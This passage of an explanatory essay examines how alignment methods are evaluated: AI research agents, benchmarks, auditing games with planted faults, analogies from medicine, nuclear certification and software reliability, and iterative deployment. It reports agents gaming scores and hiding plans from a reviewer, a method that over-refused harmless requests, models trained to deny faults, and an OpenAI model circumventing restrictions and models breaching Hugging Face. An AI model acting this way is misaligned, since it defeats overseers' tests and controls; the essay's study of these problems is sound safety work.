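A trial on a production model went less well. When the researchers applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had scored 0.78, so the 0.97 method may never have been tried on a production model.

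The method corrects the teacher's labels based on how strongly the student already prefers one reply to the other. On the production data, these preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues tried only one simple way of asking for the preferences, so they suspect they failed to draw them out and do not see the result as a fundamental limit. They also conclude more generally that the agents' ideas tend to rely on features of the data and models the agents worked with, and that an idea transfers only if the new setting has those features.

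### How the agents cheated

Some of the agents raised their scores without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, and ignored the teacher.
- On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also grouped solutions by the AI model that had probably written them, and learned which groups were more often right.
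- Agents changed their answer to a single test question, watched whether the overall score rose, and so discovered the correct label.
- In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model with different random starting points, kept the luckiest and used it to train the next generation.

Anthropic reports that the researchers caught and disqualified these entries. None of the researchers had predicted them. Limiting how many times an agent could submit answers did not help much either, unless the limit was as low as about ten in hundreds of hours. With higher limits, agents rationed their submissions and carried on.

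The usual defence against this is to test on data from a different source. But in this experiment, some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on the data from other sources, because it contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets, as they did when they moved methods from chat to mathematics and coding.

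They conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from coming up with ideas to designing evaluations. An hour of an agent's work cost about $22, so a manager could afford to have agents try a very large number of approaches. But adding approaches cannot make up for a poor test, as the earlier calculation of false passes showed.

### Ten failures and several tests for each

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a follow-up with much broader measures in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known alignment failures, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful help from a model). For each failure, they picked one small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) and three to five benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions.

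Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They could train the model for about 30 minutes per method, and they never saw the test questions. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root. If a method left even one benchmark unimproved, its total fell to zero, so it could not win by doing very well on just one. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

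The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting how a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants. Chen and colleagues then tested the top-ranked method for each failure on a withheld benchmark, and it beat the untrained model in all ten cases. The methods they selected for further testing also kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

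The best of these checks used Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models. One AI model plays the user and tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns in invented situations, and a judge model grades the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. Chen and colleagues had used the withheld benchmarks, but not Petri, to choose among the leading methods. The selected methods did better than the untrained models on almost every type of failure and length of conversation.

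These checks stayed fairly close to the original task. Chen and colleagues deliberately withheld only benchmarks that tested the same mechanism as the ones the agents worked on. A model that lies under pressure may need a different remedy from one that lies because someone tells it to. For power seeking, the withheld benchmark was a set of unseen games from a collection the agents had already used.

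Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people submitted one. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high on average.

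In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version closed 65% of the gap using only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was tuning its data to the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

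Cheating was less common this time. An AI monitor found attempts in 39 of 1,601 transcripts. In most of them, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. Only one of these entries reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cheating, because the agents still tended to reveal their intentions in their written reasoning, though later models might not.

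Chen and colleagues report substantial limits. They did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and agents cannot optimise against a failure that has no benchmark. Their check for lost abilities could miss a drop of 11 to 13 percentage points. The models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five. Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, has a more modest title and describes general capability as "largely" preserved.

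### Better than nothing, or better than the runner-up?

Most of these results compare a winning method with an untrained model. A manager deciding which methods to cut needs to know whether a higher-scoring method is better than a lower-scoring one. Chen and colleagues tested this for two failures by running Petri on methods from different parts of the benchmark ranking. In the table, lower scores mean safer behavior.

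| Method's place in the benchmark ranking | Petri score for deception | Petri score for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page, so that the model follows them. For both failures, the benchmarks separated poor methods from decent ones but were much less useful for separating decent methods from the best. On deception, the top-ranked method did no better than the middle-ranked one, and the method near the bottom left the model less honest than no training would have, even though it slightly improved the benchmark scores.

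Chen and colleagues warn that four methods for each of two failures are too few to establish a pattern. Small models may also have little room to improve beyond the level the middle methods reached. If the pattern does hold, a manager could use benchmarks to cut the worst methods but would have little reason to drop the runner-up.

Two further runs are harder to dismiss as a limit of the models. The agents had to propose methods that another AI model judged unusual, and Chen and colleagues compared the winners with those from the ordinary runs. On sycophancy, the unusual method closed 34% of the gap on the benchmarks, against 23% for the ordinary one, but under Petri it did worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no training. On power seeking, both methods closed 41% of the gap, but the unusual one was far safer under Petri. If Petri was right, the benchmarks ranked the two sycophancy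 methods in the wrong order and missed a large difference between the two methods for reducing power seeking. Petri is itself a proxy and may have been wrong in either case, but a manager would still have had to choose between the methods.

A measure can also reward the wrong thing. In a run on a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, the agents worked on ten kinds of harm at once. The submission with the highest safety score got 48 on a scale where 100 is perfect, partly by refusing harmless requests. It would have won if Chen and colleagues had not added a check for such refusals in advance. The best submission that passed the check scored only 22.

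### Why the August methods transferred better

The most likely reason is that agents in August had to satisfy several tests, whereas those in April worked on one chat task. Chen and colleagues have some direct evidence for this from a group of agents that worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but on two others it closed 2% and −12%, making the model slightly worse on the second. It still closed 69% on the withheld benchmark, so its gains carried over to other benchmarks, but not reliably.

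Chen and colleagues repeated this for jailbreaks with three groups of agents, each working on a different benchmark. Each group made good progress on its own benchmark, but when its best method was tested on three benchmarks the group had not used, the average change was close to zero. They conclude that it is hard to tell in advance which single benchmark will lead to methods that transfer.

The August tests were also easier to pass in some ways. A method counted as transferring if it beat the untrained model on the same kind of failure, and April's best method also met that standard on both mathematics and code. The April failure that matters most to a developer was on a production model, and the August study did not repeat that test. Chen and colleagues moved finished methods only to models with up to 14 billion parameters. They had Sonnet 5 start a new search on Opus 4.8 itself, so they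 did not learn whether a method discovered on a small model would have worked there.

This matters for a manager who hopes to compare approaches cheaply on small models and fund the best one at full scale. The August results make it more plausible that agents can improve a large model when they work on it directly, but they provide little evidence that a ranking made on small models will hold for a much larger one.

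### Planting a fault and looking for it

Another weakness of benchmarks is that they measure only the faults somebody thought to include. Researchers can also use model organisms, which are models with a deliberately planted fault, to test whether people or tools can detect it. This is useful because, as Africa and Mani (2026) explain in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, researchers often do not know the correct answer when misalignment arises naturally.

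In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran an auditing game, in which one team trains a model with a hidden fault and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams examined the model and three discovered its hidden aim. The model had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that aim. Some teams used sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can try to label.

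Three successes out of four is encouraging, but four teams are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for similar teams attempting the same audit runs from about 19% to 99%. And since the only model in the game was faulty, the result doesn't show how often the teams would have wrongly reported a fault in a sound one.

People also cannot play the same auditing game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, add that auditors vary in skill and that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible. They therefore built AI agents to do the auditing, which can repeat a game without remembering the answer.

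### Detection rates

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the newer audit benchmarks. It consists of 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some are easy to notice, such as constant flattery. Others appear only in certain situations, such as a bias towards Russia's interests in policy discussions. Because the models often admitted to their behaviour when asked, Sheshadri and colleagues trained them further to deny it.

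An auditing agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, succeeding if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation as its only tool, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another AI model to write many varied openings for the target model to complete as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Because the agent had ten guesses per run, a manager can't tell from these rates how far to trust any one guess.

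Giving the agent summaries of Petri's conversations slightly lowered its overall success rate, to 30.9%. The summaries helped it find a model that deferred to mistaken users, which it did in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but it also spent less time on its own questions and missed behaviours it would otherwise have found. Sheshadri and colleagues used Petri's standard scenarios, which they note mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage. This objection applies less to the results of Chen and colleagues, who wrote scenarios for each failure they studied, than to treating a good Petri score as evidence that a model has no unknown faults.

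Developers already use Petri in this more general way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 320 audits per model, in which the model could weaken a safety control over itself even though its task did not require doing so. The developer discarded audits in which the model seemed to recognise the test, but this cannot catch cases where a model recognises the test without mentioning it.

False alarms matter because an auditor who accuses every model will find every fault. Some studies measure both:

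- *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested whether an agent could tell models that someone had trained for harmful purposes from harmlessly customised ones. With a full set of tools and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 56.2% of the harmful models. Extra tools did not always help, and the agent had difficulty clearing harmless models.
- *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) looked for deliberate underperformance by comparing a model's pattern of answers with those of 171 genuine models. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the method caught 80% to 100% of models that underperformed selectively, but only 18% to 70% of those that did so uniformly. Each figure comes from about ten runs.

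In the first of these studies, 44% of the harmful models would have passed the audit at a 1% false-alarm rate, whereas the invented test in the earlier example of four alignment approaches wrongly passed only 30%. Even at a 5% false-alarm rate, the auditor caught only 60.1% of the harmful models. Very narrow faults can be even harder to detect. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that audits based only on conversation missed a planted loyalty unless the auditors knew whom it served, though the audits raised no false alarms on untrained models.

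Even the "known answer" is not always certain. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller models released with AuditBench before using them. Only seven met its requirement of showing the planted behaviour in more than half of the relevant cases and clearly more often than the original model. The paper's new detection method worked on all seven, which is a good result for clear faults but doesn't show how well the method would detect faint ones.

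### Are planted faults too easy to find?

Some researchers worry that these results are too optimistic, because brief extra training on one odd behaviour may leave traces inside a model that are easy to find. A fault that developed gradually during normal training might be more spread out and harder to detect.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether several interpretability tools could find harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, that they had trained into small models. They planted each quirk in up to seven ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. The usual ways of planting a quirk add a separate round of training at the end. Mixing examples of the quirk into one of the original training stages, which is more realistic, often made it harder to find. Training a new model on the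 answers of a quirky one usually hid the quirk even better.

Planted faults can also be harder to find than they should be. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the extra training that plants a fault often damages the model in other ways, for example by making it repeat itself or give one-word answers. In one collection, they used a gentler method to retrain 80 damaged models with the same hidden rules. The logit lens, an interpretability tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, improved most at revealing the rule in the models that had recovered most of their general ability. In a second collection, it also worked better on models that were more like the original.

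Both studies used models with only one or two billion parameters, and neither directly compared planted faults with natural ones. Together, their results make it hard to know how to adjust a detection rate from an auditing game for real faults. The rate might be too high because the planted fault left obvious marks, or too low because the training damaged the model or taught it to deny the fault.

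Which tool works best also depends on how the fault was planted. In AuditBench, the tool that raised the overall success rate to 58% found the planted behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned it from documents describing it. Other models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had been given the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. No tool beat ordinary questioning by more than 2.1 percentage points on those models, and most made the agent do worse. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of planted fault best resembles the faults of future models, so they recommend testing tools on many kinds.

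### The case for relying on them anyway

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger argues that if developers eventually cannot tell whether a finished model is aligned, they will have to trust the process that trained it. He suspects that the strongest evidence for such a process will come from careful tests on model organisms beforehand. Developers would then have to generalise from those tests to models they cannot check.

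Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is more doubtful about that last step. It accepts that auditing games have often gone well, but says it is unclear how far the results apply to real situations, and notes that auditors in one recent game failed to identify the faulty model. It suggests that researchers could, in theory, measure how well a model can evade detection and use this to decide how much to trust a clean audit. A clean result would deserve more trust if the same auditors had caught a fault that a model tried hard to hide.

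The detection studies are only indirect evidence about Hubinger's proposal, because they test whether an auditor can find a fault, while he wants to know whether a training process prevents or removes one. A fault that is easy to find may still be hard to remove. Africa and Mani used model organisms more as Hubinger intends. They gave models known faults and then applied consistency training, which teaches a model to behave the same way across different versions of a prompt. Chen and colleagues cite the work as showing that consistency training can reinforce misaligned tendencies a model already has. A manager funding consistency training might not have received this warning from a test on apparently healthy models.

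Removing every planted fault would be stronger evidence that a training process works if the faults were of many kinds and planted in many ways than if they came from one collection of similar models. The evidence would be stronger still if the faults had arisen in a realistic way. Hubinger next wants to build model organisms of the problem that worries him most, training on long real-world tasks. If such training produced a misaligned model in the laboratory, researchers could test remedies on a fault much closer to the one he fears.

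## What have other fields done when the final outcome could not be tested?

Doctors, nuclear weapons designers and software engineers have all had to approve treatments, weapons or programs before they could observe the outcome that mattered. Doctors can use records of past patients to check whether a measurement made today predicts what happens later. Weapons designers have a trusted physical theory and data from earlier explosions. Software engineers can run a safety-critical program for thousands of hours in conditions close to real use. Alignment researchers have a little of each kind of evidence, and they have the least about the failures they fear most.

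### Medicine: when the measurement improves and the patients die

A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, which can cause extra beats, in which a ventricle contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* gives the reasoning for treating them: extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that quickly kills, so a drug that suppresses them should save lives. Doctors could count extra beats on a portable monitor, which was much faster than waiting to see who died.

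In 1987 researchers began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out whether this was true. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, they enrolled 1,498 people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour. They gave 755 of them either encainide or flecainide, and the other 743 a placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but the patients who took them were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on the placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and 3.6 times as likely to die of a disturbed heart rhythm (1.7 to 7.9). The researchers halted both drugs in 1989, after following patients for an average of ten months. They then tested another drug, ethmozine, and stopped that trial in 1992 because deaths rose again, as *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts.

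The drugs removed extra heartbeats but made fatal abnormal rhythms more likely, a danger that counting extra beats could not reveal. Philosophers of medicine often cite the case to show that trials are better evidence than reasoning about mechanisms. Holman, also a philosopher of medicine, disagrees and argues that the drug industry's financial interests distorted the evidence. Safety data from the early 1980s had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with heart disease, so a fuller account of the mechanism would have included the danger.

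In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard for surrogate endpoints. The idea was that if a trial shows that a treatment affects the surrogate, researchers should be able to conclude that it affects the real outcome too. In practice, researchers usually check four conditions:

- The treatment improves the outcome that patients care about.
- It also improves the surrogate.
- The surrogate and the outcome are correlated.
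- Once researchers account for the surrogate, the treatment has no further effect on the outcome.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because it requires the treatment's whole effect to pass through the surrogate. In CAST, the drugs reduced the extra beats but deaths rose, so the drugs must have affected survival by another route. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this requirement very high and probably unrealistic. The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* considers Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use.

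Researchers can check these conditions only in a trial that measured the real outcome, and by then they already know whether that treatment works. The surrogate therefore saves time only for later treatments, which may work through a different mechanism.

Some surrogates can stand in for the final outcome. People with relapsing-remitting multiple sclerosis have attacks of symptoms, and many become more disabled over time. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* examined whether attacks in the first year could substitute for the progression of disability at two years in patients taking the drug natalizumab. It used four statistical methods, one of them based on Prentice's criteria, and concluded that first-year attacks were a full surrogate. The success is modest, since it shortens the wait by a year and concerns a single drug. Antibody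 levels were used in a similar way for COVID-19 vaccines only after large trials had counted who fell ill.

Doctors can also apply a bad result too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that after CAST, they avoided flecainide in many heart conditions the trial had never studied.

Milder alignment failures have already occurred in released models. Users complain when a model flatters them or breaks their code, so developers could check which benchmarks predicted those complaints. Nobody has a comparable record of AI systems trying to seize power, and a benchmark that predicts flattery may not predict that.

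Even a benchmark with a good record could mislead developers about a new training method if the method raises the score in an unusual way. Chen and colleagues' August experiment may offer a small example: the low-ranked deception method raised benchmark scores but left the model less honest.

### Nuclear weapons: certification without explosions

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests by its own count, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). The first was in 1945, and it stopped testing after 1992. Since about 2002, the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the head of US Strategic Command have had to assess each year whether the weapons are still safe and reliable, and to report to the president and Congress.

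Nuclear weapons scientists rely on computer simulations and on experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) describes two kinds of experiment. In one, scientists replace the plutonium with a similar material that cannot sustain a chain reaction, then use enough pressure and shock to make it flow like a liquid. In the other, they compress real plutonium with explosives but keep it below the critical point. The United States had done 34 of these subcritical experiments by August 2025.

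Since 2001 the laboratories have organised the evidence by a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed the method in 2005. Its report, Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues' *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, explains it with the example of a petrol engine. If the spark is too weak, the fuel does not ignite. Above a certain threshold it does, and the energy released hardly depends on the strength of the spark. An engineer therefore only has to be sure that the spark will exceed the threshold, and doesn't have to predict its exact strength. A warhead has a series of such thresholds, and the explosion has to pass each one.

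The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, give an example with a detonator. Suppose it needs 100 volts to fire, give or take 5, and the firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin is the difference between the two voltages, and the uncertainty is the sum of the two possible errors:

margin ÷ uncertainty = (150 − 100) ÷ (10 + 5) = 3.3

A ratio above 1 means that the detonator should fire even if both errors are as bad as the engineers think possible. How far above 1 the ratio needs to be depends on how they define uncertainty. If they define it as one standard deviation and the errors follow a normal curve, a ratio of 3 gives slightly better than 99.8% assurance. If extreme errors are more common than the normal curve implies, the same ratio gives less assurance.

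Engineers can measure all of these numbers for a detonator by firing many detonators. They cannot do this for the nuclear parts, so they estimate the numbers from simulation and expert judgement, both of which depend heavily on the old tests. The laboratories tune adjustable settings in the simulation codes until the results match selected test data, then estimate the remaining error largely by comparing simulations with measurements from past explosions. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* calls comparison with experiment the only connection between a simulation and reality. It also warns that the codes leave out some physical processes, perhaps including important ones that nobody has recognised.

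Even an archive this large has little data on any one weapon, because only a small fraction of the tests bear directly on its design. A further JASON review, *Plutonium Aging* (2026), cautioned that some statistical analyses of the material are "difficult, and risky", especially those using historical data from tests not designed to answer the question.

The laboratories faced a harder problem when they proposed a new warhead that they would never test. The National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program* concluded that they could in principle certify such a design if it was "close" enough to ones that had already exploded successfully. The report much preferred a design that lay between two tested ones to one that lay beyond them all. But it found no accepted way to measure closeness and could not offer one. Congress denied the warhead funding for 2008.

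The method's record is hard to judge because, without test explosions, nobody has checked the certifications against the outcome. Officials have relied on it for more than two decades, and in March 2026 the nominee to head US nuclear forces endorsed the latest certification and saw no need for test explosions (Air Force Times, *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*, 2026). Their confidence comes from well-understood physics, continuing experiments and agreement among experts.

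Alignment researchers are in a much worse position. They have no accepted theory for calculating how a change in training will alter what a model pursues, and no full list of the thresholds that matter. Margins can make sense for abilities. If a model falls far short of the skill needed to break out of a company's network, its developers do not need to know exactly how far. But they have no comparable measure of how close a model is to turning against them.

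Test results from today's models could eventually form an archive for judging later ones. But if physicists cannot agree on how to measure how similar two warheads are, even though they largely understand the physics, alignment researchers should expect more trouble comparing two generations of AI models.

The National Academies also distinguish two kinds of 90% confidence. In one, manufacturing varies and 90% of the devices will work, so using two raises the chance that at least one works to 99%. In the other, all the devices are practically identical, and there is a 90% chance that the design is sound. A second device then does not improve the odds, because either both work or both fail. Copies of an AI model are identical in this sense, so if training has left a harmful goal in one, a company cannot expect much protection from having another copy check its work.

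### Software: how many passes are enough?

Builders of civil aircraft often aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why such a strict target is reasonable. If a critical system failed at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They also note that the official requirement leaves out software faults.

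A simple calculation shows what a clean test record can establish. If a system fails in each independent trial with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time gives the upper limit:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

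Suppose a company wants to show that its coding model sabotages fewer than one task in a million. The company would have to check three million tasks and find no sabotage. If customers gave the model ten million tasks a day, a rate just under the limit would still mean almost ten acts of sabotage daily.

Aircraft systems must fail so rarely that measuring their failure rate by testing would take too long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for a failure would still be 114 years, and engineers could rarely afford to test more than ten.

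Fixing faults as they appear does not solve this problem. The most troublesome faults tend to show up first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running.

Engineers can't rely on backups either. If three separately written programs each fail on one input in a million, and the system uses the majority answer, it should fail on about three inputs in a trillion, provided the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. One explanation is that different programmers make mistakes on the same hard inputs.

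Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can show which of two development methods produces better software at failure rates that are measurable and acceptable in ordinary products, but not at the extremely low rates that the most critical systems require. The order might be reversed at those rates, so anyone choosing a method for such systems has to extrapolate or rely on arguments that no experiment can settle.

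But the limit depends on the system. By Butler and Finelli's figures, if a program handles only one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, it would need about 16 months of testing to reach the same standard. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one useful case, but accepts that this will not always be practical.

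AI developers have an advantage here, since they can run thousands of copies of a model at once and are often interested in failure rates much higher than one in a billion. Their difficulty is that the rule of three assumes each trial is a fair sample of real use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that engineers have no method for predicting a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, three million trials without a failure show only how it behaves in tests.

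### Making the argument explicit

Since testing alone cannot justify such strong claims, most of the confidence has to come from elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how little a clean record adds for someone who starts with no other knowledge. If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is:

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one, and only a 10% chance of running another 9,000. A test of that length justifies expecting a million hours only if the engineer already had good reason to expect them.

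One such reason might be that the same development method has worked before. On similar assumptions, a method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n* has an (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2) chance of succeeding next time. This bears on Hubinger's proposal to trust the process that trained a model when nobody can check the model itself. If an alignment method had demonstrably worked on ten generations of models, its record alone would still leave about an 8% chance of failure on the eleventh, even if the eleventh were no harder to align than the others.

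Safety engineers combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor, the main claim might be that the system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. Narrower claims support the main one, for instance that the engineers have identified every condition that calls for a shutdown, that the program detects each of them, and that the equipment then shuts the reactor down. The developer has to support each claim with evidence, such as test results, proofs or operating records, and explain why the evidence is sufficient.

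Traditional software safety standards tell developers which procedures to follow, often without good evidence that the procedures make software safer. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommended starting instead from explicit claims about dependability, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. Britain's Ministry of Defence has also asked contractors to justify their software by arguing from evidence to such claims. A reviewer who doubts the conclusion can find the step in the argument that seems weak and ask for better evidence.

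A safety case can still be wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses are "so often wrong" when they conclude that accidents are improbable enough to authorise a system. He does not attribute these errors to dishonesty. In 1993, he and Littlewood complained that engineers usually combined different kinds of evidence informally and often unconvincingly. They found that even rigorously combining a good track record with a long failure-free test raised confidence only moderately.

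*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) adds that people can rarely be certain of a safety claim, so expert judgement will always play a part. A small doubt can outweigh everything else in the case. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in a million uses, but has no idea how it would behave if that judgement is wrong. In the worst case it would fail every time, so the expert can promise only that the chance of failure on the next use is at most about 1%. Better evidence for the one-in-a-million figure would hardly lower that limit unless it also reduced the 1% doubt.

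For alignment, the main claim might be that a model will not sabotage its developers' research. Audits and evidence from inside the model could both support this claim. But a case that relies on audits must also show that the model behaves in real use as it does during audits. Doctors would support such a claim with past outcomes, weapons designers with physics, and software engineers with trials that closely match real use. Developers do not yet have an adequate version of any of these for a model that can recognise its tests.

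## Can gradual deployment take the place of the missing test?

A developer that cannot fully test an alignment method in advance could release models in small steps, watch for failures and correct them in the next model. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI's 2025 statement of principles, says the company once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump, so it treated early systems with far more caution than their abilities seemed to require. OpenAI now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that it should make each new system safe by learning from the current one.

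Real use has an advantage over any test because the model is already in the conditions that matter. Nobody has to argue that the results carry over, and developers see failures they never thought to look for. In the plan published by the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond also sees real benefits in releasing models while they are still weak, and compares this to learning by doing.

One critic of Hubinger's essay expects developers to survive many alignment failures and learn from them. The critic cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025. Everyone could see the fault, and developers learned what to avoid. The critic adds that pessimists expected AI to surpass human ability almost at once and to pursue its goals ruthlessly, and that neither prediction has held up.

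### A failure that OpenAI caught

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the policy in practice. The company had built a model that could work on one problem for very long periods, and gave some staff limited, monitored access to it. The model soon did things that the pre-release tests had not covered. In one case, it had been told to post some results only on the company's chat system, but the instructions for the benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and posted the results there. Earlier models had given up when the restrictions blocked them.

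OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions and added a monitor that examines a whole session instead of one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

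OpenAI also reports that improving a model's results on tests derived from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. Doctors need this kind of check before they trust a surrogate endpoint, but OpenAI gives no figures for it. On his blog, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the pause and the openness, but objected that such fixes make incidents rarer without changing a model's underlying willingness to break rules to finish a task.

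On 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI published this account, its investigators connected suspicious activity on its own network with a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI models had caused both during internal cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tests ran without the company's customer safeguards or the monitoring of written reasoning that it used elsewhere. Its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI already knew that persistent models would work around restrictions, but it had not extended its safeguards everywhere it ran them.

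### The first attempt that has to succeed

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that if a problem can be solved by trying something, looking at the result and trying again, people will probably solve it. Wentworth therefore wants alignment research to concentrate on cases where that process fails. This could happen if AI improves too fast for anyone to react, or if a fault stays hidden.

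In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that engineers can study an AI's failures only until it is able to kill everyone, so methods developed on weaker systems have to work the first time on a stronger one. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test at length on the ground but may be unable to repair after launch.

Clara Collier, reviewing the book in Asterisk magazine, replied that this argument relies on a sudden leap in ability, which the book hardly defends. She argued that if progress is gradual, people can learn from systems only slightly weaker than the first dangerous one. Max Harms, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, answered that even gradual progress leads to a first time when AI systems could take over.

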